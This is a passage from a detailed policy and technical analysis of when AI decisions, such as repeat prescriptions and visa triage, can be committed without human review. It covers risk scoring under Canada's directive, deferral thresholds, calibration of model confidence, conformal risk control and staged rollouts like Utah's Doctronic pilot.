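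A type of decision should count as low-risk only if it does acceptably well on all six criteria. Adding up a score for each criterion is not enough, because five good scores do not compensate for a fatal outcome on the sixth.

### How Canada assigns a level

Canada's federal government does add up points to assess risk, and its directive on automated decisions requires departments to do this before using a system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the requirement covers systems that fully or partly automate a decision about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes software that only gives an officer a recommendation and software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria a machine has worked out. It does not include software that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. A department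 therefore cannot avoid the assessment by having an officer sign at the end, whereas under the British rules described earlier, real human review takes a decision out of the solely automated category.

The assessment is a questionnaire that includes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated May 2026). Questions about data account for 55 of these points and questions about the impact of the decision for 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the kind of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to manage the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

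| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51% to 75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person |

The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior-level accountability and testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division between Levels II and III and added that at the lower levels, people take part in quality assurance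 and can override the system's decisions. In the current questionnaire, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

The division is based on a principle of administrative law, given in the directive's glossary, that more significant decisions require more procedural fairness. A mistake at Level II should be brief and correctable, so a chance to challenge it afterwards may be enough. At Level III the correction could come too late, so somebody has to consider the case beforehand. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly accepts in a checklist on human intervention that lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight, as long as the organisation defines and documents it.

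The principle is sound, but the scoring can depart from it because a decision's seriousness alone cannot trigger the requirement for human involvement. The questions on impact and on the kind of decision are together worth 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them, including those on reversibility, would stay at Level II if it scored no more than 24 of the 109 points available elsewhere. In practice, software that makes such serious decisions would probably use sensitive personal data and score higher.

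The 15% deduction can also remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. A system that scores 95 points is at 56%, which is Level III, and the requirement applies. With enough mitigation, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which is below the threshold. Some mitigation measures, such as a good appeals process, reduce harm directly. Others, such as consulting more people, may improve the design but do not help an applicant who receives a wrong decision.

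Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never studied whether its errors are reversible will therefore score lower than one that has studied them and found that they aren't. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would also give departments a reason to find out.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had published seven assessments by late 2023, all at Level II, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023). The systems included one that helps process refugee sponsorships and one that looks for patterns of fraud. Each rating may be right, but a scale that gives such different systems the same level does little to distinguish between them.

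### The clinic's requests

The invented clinic's monthly requests include many types of decision. The table applies the six criteria to wrong decisions of four types.

| Criterion | Issue a moisturiser | Issue ramipril | Issue a blood thinner | Refuse ramipril |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Irritated skin | A fall or kidney damage | Fatal bleeding | Rising blood pressure |
| Reversibility | Easy | Usually, if someone acts soon | Often impossible | Easy within a few days |
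| Time until noticed | Days, or it hardly matters | Perhaps months | Perhaps not until a bleed | About a day |
| Room for discretion | Very little | Some | Considerable | Some |
| Vulnerability | Mixed | Many older patients | Many older patients | Many older patients |
| Ease of appeal | A phone call | The patient sees nothing to contest | The patient sees nothing to contest | A phone call |

Issuing a moisturiser is low-risk, but issuing a blood thinner is not, and improving the AI won't change that. With ramipril, the main problem is the time it takes to notice an error. The clinic could limit this type of decision to patients who are on an unchanged dose, have had recent kidney tests and say that nothing has changed, which would exclude many of the dangerous cases. It could also check with each patient after a month to catch errors sooner. Without such changes, issuing ramipril should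 not count as low-risk, even though most errors would do no harm.

Refusing ramipril is lower-risk than issuing it on several criteria, because the patient will notice, complain and get her tablets, as long as she can reach someone by phone. This is a problem for the most common rule about outcomes, which lets a system approve automatically but leaves refusals to a person.

### Automatic approval and human refusal

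Canada's visitor visas follow a version of this rule. IRCC began using data analytics to sort applications from China and India in 2018, and IRCC (2022) announced that it would extend the practice to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tools now also approve eligibility, which is one part of the decision, for routine applications. Complex applications go straight to an officer for a full review. For routine applications, an officer still runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision, and can overturn the eligibility finding. Some of the rules come from officers and others from machine learning on past files, but staff review them all, and the system cannot change them by itself.

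A few decisions are fully automated. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two kinds of application for which a system can also give final approval: some requests for emergency travel from Ukraine, and some for the electronic authorisation that many visa-exempt visitors need before they fly to Canada. The second system has no published impact assessment because IRCC built it before assessments were compulsory.

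None of these tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal to an officer, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister. The 2023 directive did not require this limit at Level II, and Canadian immigration law allows automated systems to make decisions. IRCC therefore adopted a stricter rule than the tools' risk level required, though a system that could refuse applications might have received a higher risk score.

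American rules on health insurance also single out denials. California's SB 1120, a 2024 law, forbids an insurer's AI tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another health professional competent to judge medical necessity must make that decision. The ban does not mention approvals. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment, which seems incompatible with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each PxDx denial. Without a requirement like Arizona's, the people responsible for denials may simply sign what the system recommends.

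In September 2026, California also passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. Dismissal is a strong candidate for human decision because the worker loses a job she already has and may have no income while she contests the dismissal.

### The argument from a claim

Supporters of the asymmetry can argue that a wrongful refusal harms someone who had a claim. A person who meets the conditions for a benefit or an insured treatment is owed it, and if the system refuses her, she has to work to get it. A wrongful approval gives the applicant something she was not owed, and the cost is usually spread across taxpayers or policyholders, who will hardly notice it. A person applying to visit a country has a weaker claim, since no country is obliged to admit tourists. But if she meets the published conditions, she can fairly expect the same answer as others who meet them.

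Discretion is another reason to treat automatic approvals as lower-risk than automatic refusals. An official can often make an exception for someone who fails the ordinary test, but seldom has grounds to refuse someone who passes. An automatic refusal therefore removes a chance of leniency, while an automatic approval takes nothing from the applicant. In a book edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024), the legal scholar Oriol Mir distinguishes automated decisions by whether they are favourable and, separately, by whether they are discretionary. The two distinctions overlap in practice because discretion matters most to people who would otherwise be refused.

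Automatic approvals are also less likely to change the outcome. IRCC's tool is meant to approve only applications that an officer would very likely have approved anyway. If it works as intended, most of the applicants it approves get the same answer sooner.

### Approvals that cause harm

The argument assumes that what is approved benefits the recipient and harms nobody else. Neither assumption holds for a medicine the hospital has stopped. The ramipril patient has no claim to a drug that would damage her kidneys, and she gains nothing from avoiding a refusal. A wrongly issued gun licence may lead to the death of someone who never applied for one.

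Even a payment can harm the person who receives it. If a benefits agency overpays a claimant for a year and then asks for the money back, she may have already spent it on rent in good faith. She is then in debt and bears a burden that was supposed to fall on taxpayers.

The best reply is to split the decision, as Canada does with visitor visas. The tool approves only eligibility, and an officer still does the security and criminal checks, where most of the risk to other people arises. This works when the harmful part can be separated from the rest, but a prescription for ramipril has no harmless part that the AI could approve alone. For such decisions, the approval has to meet the six criteria, and being an approval should not count in its favor.

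### The people in the slow queue

Automatic approval speeds up easy cases, while the rest wait for a person to review them. Whether they wait longer than before depends on how the organisation uses the time it saves.

Suppose 800 of the clinic's 1,000 requests take the prescriber half a minute each and the other 200 take three minutes each, which adds up to the usual 17 hours or so. If the AI approves the 800 easy requests, ten hours of work remain. If the clinic keeps all the prescriber's hours, the 200 difficult requests will get more attention than before. But a manager might cut her hours by 80% because the AI now handles 80% of the requests. She would then have three hours and 20 minutes, enough for about 67 of the difficult requests, and the other 133 patients would wait. A patient who ran out of tablets while waiting would be as badly off as if the request had been refused.

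IRCC says a main reason for its tools is to let officers concentrate on complex cases, and that the tools reduce waiting times for all applicants. But in its briefing for the minister, it concedes that an application's complexity will always be a key factor in how long it takes. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's impact assessment for visitor visas with thousands of applicants' Reddit posts. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the study found that delays disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the assessment rated such effects as at most moderate and reversible.

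The study cannot show how much delay automated sorting caused, because people who post about their visas are not a random sample and cannot know whether sorting delayed their files. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge how a tool classified them. The study does show that a delay can fail the test of reversibility, because someone who misses a wedding cannot attend it later. SB 1120 is more realistic about delay, because it lists delaying care alongside denying it.

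Sorting may also change how officers read the remaining files. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants qualify and a tool correctly approves 60. Of the 40 left, 30 qualify. An officer who used to refuse one applicant in ten now has to refuse one in four, even if she and the tool make no mistakes. She could easily start to doubt every file. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, argues that once a file is flagged as high-risk, automation bias leads officers to look for reasons to refuse it. She also cites internal figures that suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary application.

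A visitor record lets someone extend a stay in Canada. IRCC says its officers approve most of the visitor-record applications that its tool does not. It also trains officers not to treat the absence of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. But according to New Canadian Media, no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes. It could, because some of the rules come from past decisions. If officers used to approve too few applicants from one country, a tool trained on their files may classify fewer of that country's applications as routine. The tool would not refuse any of these applicants, but more of them would wait longer.

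Besides setting a maximum wait, an organisation can publish how long different groups spend in the queue. It could also hide the sorting result from the person who decides. IRCC does something similar with its fraud tool, whose outputs do not go directly to the officers who decide individual applications. Hiding the result would not help much if every routine file had already left the queue, so the clinic might leave some easy requests among the difficult ones.

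### Small errors in large numbers

Decisions that are low-risk for each person can still do a lot of harm in total. Suppose an AI system issued all of England's repeat prescriptions, up to 410 million a year, and got 1% of them wrong, and one in 1,000 of the wrong ones put somebody in hospital. (Both rates are invented.) Each prescription would carry a one in 100,000 risk of hospital admission, but the total would be up to 4,100 admissions a year.

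Human prescribers' errors also add up, so the AI's total should be compared with the number of admissions they would have caused. If they would have caused 5,000, the AI is an improvement. A large total is a reason to assess the size of the harm both for a single decision and for a year of decisions, but it is not by itself an argument against automation. Canada's questionnaire partly provides for this assessment by suggesting more frequent reassessment when a service handles high volumes.

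Automatic approval also creates a problem that automatic refusal doesn't, because some people will shape their applications to fit once they learn what gets approved. An insurer that pays every claim under £100 without review will receive many claims just under that amount, and the error rate it measured beforehand will no longer apply. IRCC keeps its rules secret partly for this reason, but secrecy also makes the rules harder for honest applicants to challenge. Randomly checking approved cases is a better protection, because applicants who know the rules still can't know whether their own case will be checked.

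### Where approval-only automation fails

Approving an application is as risky as refusing one when the supply is fixed, because each approval leaves less for others. If a council has 50 places in a housing scheme and automatically approves the first 50 qualified applicants, the 51st gets nothing, and no person has considered whether her need was greater.

A rule that allows only favourable outcomes to be automatic also fails when it is unclear which outcome is favourable. A woman whose mammogram is cleared by an AI is glad of the result, but she also misses out on a radiologist's reading. A "benign" label in skin screening similarly denies the patient an appointment. The rule would permit both decisions if they were judged by how the patient feels, but not if they were judged by the care she gets. Care is the better test, because a person with an undetected cancer has a very strong claim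 to more tests.

Partial approvals cause a similar problem. If a patient asks for 28 days of tablets and the AI issues seven, the clinic's software might count this as an approval, even though she got less than she asked for. SB 1120 addresses this by covering modifications of care as well as denials. The clinic should define an approval as issuing exactly the medicine, dose and quantity requested.

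For moisturisers, the clinic can reasonably commit the AI's approvals automatically and send every proposed refusal to the prescriber, who will have very few to read. For blood thinners, the prescriber should decide every request, whether the AI proposes approval or refusal.

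## Choosing which cases go to a person

Requests of the same type can differ in how likely they are to go wrong. A moisturiser request is safer to commit when the patient's record is full and tidy than when it lists two conflicting allergies. So a clinic that allows automatic commitment for a type of decision may still want a prescriber to see the doubtful cases. To select them, it needs an estimate of how likely each proposal is to be wrong and a threshold above which a person takes over.

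### Chow's rule

The classic threshold rule comes from C. K. Chow's pattern recognition paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Fumera, Roli and Giacinto explain the rule in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). A system calculates the probability of each possible answer and picks the most probable. If that probability is below the threshold, the system "rejects" the case, meaning it gives no answer and passes the case on, typically to a person. Chow proved that if the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections.

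The threshold depends on the costs of errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at c, a fraction of that. If c is 0.2, the system should answer only when its estimated chance of being correct is above 80%. Suppose that in the clinic a review costs $5, including the prescriber's time and the patient's wait, and a wrong decision costs $500. Then c is 1%, and every proposal with more than a 1% chance of being wrong should go to the prescriber. At exactly 1%, the expected loss from committing the proposal is $5, which equals the cost of the review.

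This treats the prescriber as someone who is never wrong, which the evidence on detection rates rules out.

### A threshold for a fallible reviewer

Let p be the probability that the AI's proposal is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a review in dollars. As before, d is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct ones she makes wrong. Committing the proposal automatically has an expected cost of

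pL

If she reviews it, the clinic pays for the review, and also for the errors she misses and the errors she adds:

c + L[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f]

Automatic commitment is the cheaper choice when the first amount is no larger than the second. Dividing both by L and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≤ (c/L + f) / (d + f)

For a perfect reviewer, d = 1 and f = 0, so the threshold equals Chow's, c/L. With the figures used earlier for the clinic's prescriber (d = 50%, f = 1%), the threshold is 0.02/0.51, or about 3.9%. This is nearly four times Chow's because she removes only half the errors and adds a few.

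Assume all of the month's 1,000 requests belong to eligible types and the clinic can sort them by risk. The proposal has a 0.5% chance of being wrong in 700 of them, a 3% chance in 200, and a 10.5% chance in 100. This adds up to the usual 20 errors. Only the last group is above the threshold.

| Requests the prescriber reviews | Reviews | Wrong decisions | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
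| None | 0 | 20.0 | $10,000 |
| The 100 riskiest | 100 | 15.6 | about $8,320 |
| The 300 riskiest | 300 | 14.6 | about $8,790 |
| All | 1,000 | 19.8 | $14,900 |

Full review is the most expensive option and leaves nearly as many errors as no review, because the prescriber introduces about seven errors a month in the 700 safe requests and catches fewer than two. Adding the middle group to her queue prevents one more error, but the extra reviews cost $1,000 and the error would have cost about $530.

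With a more dangerous medicine and a better reviewer (L = $5,000, d = 90%, f = 0.2%), the threshold drops to about 0.33%, and all three groups need review. Reviewing every case then costs $24,800 a month, compared with $100,000 for reviewing none.

The higher stakes are only part of the reason. If L rises to $5,000 and the prescriber stays as she was, the threshold falls only to 2.2%, and the 700 safe requests still go through without her review. The threshold can never fall below f/(d + f), however large L becomes. For the first prescriber that minimum is about 2%, and below it her review adds more errors than it removes, as shown earlier. A clinic worried about serious harm therefore has to improve its reviewing before it can usefully review more requests.

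### What the formula leaves out

The formula assigns the same loss to both kinds of error, which is rarely right. Let M be the loss when the reviewer wrongly changes a correct proposal, and let L still be the loss when the AI's proposal is wrong. The threshold becomes (c + fM)/(dL + fM). Suppose the first prescriber is reviewing, wrongly issuing a drug costs $5,000, and wrongly refusing it costs $50. The threshold is then 0.22% when the AI proposes issuing the drug and 73% when it proposes refusing it.

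The second number means that the clinic should let almost every refusal take effect automatically, because a prescriber who second-guesses refusals will occasionally issue something dangerous, while the mistaken refusals she corrects would have done little harm. Many of the rules in the previous section require the opposite. Those rules can be defended on grounds the formula leaves out, such as the patient's claim to the medicine or the chance of an exception. The dollar values for a fall and a missed tablet are also guesses. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) deals with that problem by limiting the share of cases in each class on which the system may abstain, so nobody has to assign dollar values to the errors first.

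Before using this arithmetic to route cases, the organisation has to set aside every case in which someone is entitled to a human decision. When the clinic sends 100 requests to the prescriber and commits the other 900, those 900 are solely automated decisions in the ICO's sense. They rest on health data, and saving $6,580 a month is not a defence under Article 22B.

Explanations are harder to account for. A patient may want one from someone who considered her request, even if the review wouldn't change the outcome. The clinic could subtract the value of the explanation from the cost of the review. If the explanation were worth the full $5, the review would in effect be free, but the threshold would still be about 2%, and the clinic would keep deciding the 700 safe requests automatically. That may be acceptable for approvals, which few people want explained, but it would be a poor way to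 handle refusals.

The formula also treats d and f as fixed, although both probably depend on the routing. A prescriber who knows that every request in her queue was sent there because it looked doubtful may read more carefully, or may start refusing too many. If the clinic has time for only 60 reviews a month, she should review the 60 riskiest requests instead of using the 3.9% threshold.

### Where the probabilities come from

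A real system has to estimate p, and the threshold is useful only if the estimates are *calibrated*. In a calibrated system, about 3% of the proposals rated 3% likely to be wrong turn out to be wrong. Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer and proved that, for any rejection rate, some set of separate thresholds does at least as well as a single one. In a test with two classifiers that sorted images of English farmland by crop, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rates. However, they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to report the results, so the gain is probably overstated.

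If the clinic's AI is a language model, the simplest way to get a confidence from it is to ask. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tried this with eleven open models small enough to run on a laptop. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from a school science test and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests. The larger models were better calibrated only because they were more accurate, while their stated confidence was almost the same as the smaller models'.

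Much of this can be corrected afterwards. One of the smallest models answered about a quarter of the science questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on a set of questions with known answers, cut the gap to 3 points. A simpler method, *temperature scaling*, left it at 26. Temperature scaling pulls every confidence toward 50% but not past it, so it cannot fix a model that always states confidence above 50% and is usually wrong.

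Routing also requires ratings that separate risky requests from safe ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. An AI that rated all 1,000 of the clinic's requests 2% likely to be wrong would be perfectly calibrated, but the clinic could only use the ratings to commit everything or review everything. The saving in the table comes entirely from telling the 100 risky requests from the 700 safe ones. Shen's models were bad at this. One got 89% of the science questions right, but a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 51% of the time. The best model reached 66%. Platt scaling can't help, because it changes the confidence numbers without changing their order.

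These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a frontier system would do. They are relevant to a clinic that chooses a small model so it can keep patient data on its own machines. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes that uses the probabilities the model assigns internally to each option, because confidence expressed in words tends to be too high. The assistant passes hard cases from a fast model to a slow one and finally to a human. *Trust but Verify* (2026) replaces the single score with a procedure in which one model defends an answer step by step and another looks for weaknesses, then accepts, challenges or rejects it.

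*I-CALM* (2026) cites recent evidence that models can state low confidence and still answer when an error would have serious consequences. A model told to refer a request whenever it is unsure may therefore fail to do so. It is safer to have the model report its confidence as a number and let the separate program that holds the signing credentials compare that number with the threshold.

### Coverage and error

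Researchers call the general approach *selective prediction*. They judge a system by its *coverage*, which is the share of cases it handles itself, and by its error rate on those cases. The error rate usually falls as coverage falls. If the clinic commits all 1,000 requests, the error rate is 2%. At 90% coverage it is about 1.1%, and at 70% it is 0.5%. Either figure from a supplier is of little use without the other, because almost any system can reach a low error rate by answering only the easiest cases.

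*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, distinguishes two reasons for holding a case back. A case is ambiguous if similar cases have had different outcomes, as with a patient whose kidney results are borderline. A case is novel if the training data contained nothing like it, as with a child on a drug that the clinic otherwise gives only to adults. Most classifiers assign somewhat lower confidence to ambiguous cases, but they cannot detect novel ones and may assign them high confidence. The survey describes a separate filter that runs before the main model and checks how closely each new case resembles the training data. Such a filter can be added to an existing product, and it makes clear why a case was held back.

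The ramipril request is neither ambiguous nor novel, so it would sit among the 700 safe ones.

### Systems that learn when to defer

The choice of which cases to review should depend on whether a person would do better than the machine, whereas Chow's rule uses only the machine's chance of being wrong. Suppose two proposals each have a 6% chance of being wrong. In one, the doubt is about a kidney test that the prescriber can look up, and she would catch the error 90% of the time. In the other, it is about whether a hospital has changed the treatment without telling the clinic, and she would catch the error 5% of the time. With f at 1% and the original costs, the threshold for review is 2.2% for the first proposal and 33% for the second, so only the first is worth a minute of her time.

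*Learning to defer* builds this into training. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model to either answer a case or hand it to a particular expert, and to adapt to that expert's strengths. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) train the model to be strong where the human is weak, even if its average accuracy is lower. The practical obstacle is that the system needs examples of the expert's own decisions on cases with known answers, and may need new ones when the expert leaves. Charusaie and colleagues try to reduce the number of examples needed by choosing which cases to ask the expert about.

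Committing the second request with a 6% chance of error isn't very satisfactory either. Someone needs to call the hospital. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that learns both who should handle a case and what extra information that person should get, taking into account the cost of obtaining it. For the clinic, this could mean sending most of the doubtful requests to the prescriber as they are, and a few to a pharmacist with the hospital's discharge summary attached.

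### CoDoC

The best-known medical test of deferral is CoDoC, which a team mostly from Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), starts from the constraint that hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic product they have bought. CoDoC therefore leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and relies only on its confidence score. From past cases that include the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, it estimates at which scores the clinician was more likely than the AI to be right. It then sends new cases with those scores to a clinician and lets the AI decide the rest.

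In a test on mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC handed the cases it deferred to the usual two readers. The share of cancers found was 68.3%, against 67.6% when two readers saw everything, and the share of healthy women wrongly recalled fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. (The preprint's abstract claims 25% fewer false positives, but these rates imply a cut of about a fifth.)

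For tuberculosis, CoDoC chose between radiologists and each of five commercial AI systems for reading chest X-rays in Bangladesh. It improved on three of the systems but not on the two best. To see whether a more flexible rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the deferral system on the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it gained almost nothing. The two systems were so much better than the radiologists that their confidence scores were no help in deciding when to ask one. A hospital can run the same test on its own past cases before it pays for a referral queue.

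The study simulated these results using opinions the readers had given years earlier during ordinary work. It does not show how a radiologist would perform if she saw only the third of cases that a machine had found difficult.

Later evidence comes mostly from screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, finds that programmes which used AI to decide how much human reading each mammogram got found as many cancers as before (a ratio of 1.02) and recalled 11% fewer women. Each study had set its threshold to keep the programme's usual detection rate, so the detection result is less impressive than it looks. The effect on recalls varied widely between studies, depending on how many low-risk examinations they skipped, and recalls rose in the Córdoba trial described earlier. When AI instead replaced one of two readers, the change in recalls ranged from a modest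 fall to a 90% rise.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on last year's cases may have worked by luck. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose one so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a chosen target. For the clinic, the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) would go as follows:

1. Collect n past requests for which the correct outcome is known.
2. For each possible threshold, count the requests that the clinic would have committed automatically and got wrong. Call this number k.
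3. Choose the least cautious threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target.

With 1,000 past requests and a target of 1%, a threshold is acceptable if it lets through at most nine errors. With fewer than 99 requests, no threshold that allows any automatic commitment can be shown to meet the target, even if the AI made no errors.

The theorem holds however the AI works, but it requires past and future requests to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which came first. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise when the threshold becomes more cautious. Sending every request to a person must also satisfy the target.

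The last two conditions hold if the clinic counts only errors that the AI commits by itself, since a stricter threshold can remove such errors but not add any. They fail if the clinic also counts the prescriber's errors. In the table above, increasing reviews from 300 to 1,000 raises the total number of wrong decisions from 14.6 to 19.8. The guarantee therefore covers only the part of the service that the clinic automated, and does not establish whether patients as a whole are better off.

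Recent papers try to relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really relies on *stability*, or how little the chosen threshold depends on any single past case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that without the condition, the risk may exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as the number of past cases grows. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses data that change over time.

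The basic guarantee is also an average, over all requests and over all the samples of past cases that the clinic might have drawn. Shen uses a stricter guarantee that holds with 95% confidence for the sample actually drawn. Each model had 200 questions for setting its threshold, and only three of the 22 combinations of model and test could be certified to keep errors under 20%. In one of them, the largest model could answer 44% of the TruthfulQA questions by itself, and was wrong on 14% of those. No combination could be certified at 10%, even though that model's error rate on the science test was only about 8%, because 200 questions are too few to prove that the rate is below 10%. A clinic would want to certify an error rate closer to 0.5%.

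### How routing fails

Routing cannot catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. In the example, 3.5 of the 20 errors a month are in the safe group, and tightening the threshold will not catch them until the prescriber is reading nearly everything. Some other errors are caught only narrowly. In one of Shen's cases, a model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence with 90% confidence. Recalibration lowered this to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%, so the question went to a person. If the model's original confidence had been 95%, the question might not have been sent for review.

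Thresholds also tend to work poorly on cases unlike those they were set on. When Shen applied thresholds set on science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Recalibrating for the new test brought one model close to the limit but left another about 30 points over, because its confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right. A clinic does much the same thing when it starts to take patients from a nursing home or copies its threshold from a clinic in another town. Dvijotham and colleagues' mammography AI also got worse on an American population it had not trained on, but after they retuned CoDoC on local cases, the combination still beat both the AI and the radiologists. They report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. This is encouraging, but it depends on someone noticing that the population has changed.

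A system with a low overall error rate can still have a high one for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how accuracy changes for different groups as a system answers fewer cases. Average accuracy rose on all five of their datasets. In one, on guessing whether two sentences agree, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In another, on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell because the model was wrong about these people more often when it was more confident.

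Their medical example explains how this happens. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It will then be confident but wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube yet, who most need a diagnosis. In the clinic, the people at risk might be recent arrivals with few records. The AI finds no conflicting results for them because they have hardly any results, so their requests go through without human review. Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by training models to be equally accurate across groups before any routing, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group. At the least, a clinic should calculate coverage and error separately for new patients, older patients and any other group it has reason to worry about. Without being programmed to, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70,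 for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the reader, but it still performed worse than the reader for this group.

Finally, people change their behavior in response to the threshold. Suppose the clinic's form asks whether anything has changed since the last prescription, and patients who answer "yes" wait two days for the prescriber. Some patients will notice that answering "no" gets them their tablets the same afternoon. They may do so without meaning to lie, for example by deciding that their dizzy spells don't count. If half of the 100 riskiest requests move into the safe group, errors in that group rise from 3.5 to about 8.75 a month, and its error rate more than doubles, to about 1.2%. The clinic's own statistics would show higher coverage, a shorter queue and no drop in confidence, so the clinic would detect the change only by auditing the requests that went through. It can also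 reduce the incentive to answer "no" by having the prescriber answer the "yes" requests on the same day.

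## Moving from full review to automatic commitment

A clinic that has picked suitable requests and set a sensible threshold may still not know how its AI will perform once nobody approves each prescription. In a *staged release*, the clinic removes human review one step at a time, so it can find out while a person can still catch some of the errors. Each step ends at a *gate*, a condition the service must meet before the next step begins.

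### From silent testing to a sampling audit

The first stage is silent testing. The AI makes a proposal for every real request, but nobody at the clinic sees it, and the prescriber works as before. At this stage, the AI cannot harm a patient or influence the prescriber. The clinic then compares the AI's proposals with the prescriber's decisions. Because the prescriber also makes mistakes, a second clinician should decide who was right when the two differ, without knowing which answer came from the AI. The second clinician should also read a random sample of the cases where they agreed, in case both missed the same thing.

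The next stage is suggest-only, in which the prescriber approves every case. This stage shows whether the screen and the queue work, but it measures the AI less accurately because she now sees its proposals. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, five times as often as the clinic's. If she catches half of its errors and never objects to a correct proposal, she will agree with it 95% of the time, and it will look quite good.

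In the third stage, the AI commits decisions automatically and the prescriber reviews all of them afterwards. This saves her no time. But if a clinic skipped this stage and went straight from approving every case to auditing a tenth of them, it would find far fewer errors from the moment they began to reach patients. Only the last stage, the sampling audit, saves her much time.

### Doctronic's three phases

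Utah is trying a version of this with Doctronic, whose AI began handling prescription renewals there in January 2026. Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine on the approved list described earlier. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies, recent tests and other drugs she takes. The AI also checks her prescription history in Surescripts, a national network, and refers her to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription at a different dose.

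Published accounts disagree about the phases. Dinsmore describes a doctor reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts a 10% sample in the second phase. The signed agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is more cautious. Doctors review every decision before it takes effect for the first 250 patients and after it takes effect for the next 1,000, then move to a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

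The state has since changed the first count. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move. The count is now per group, as Dinsmore reported, but the second phase is a full retrospective review, not a sample.

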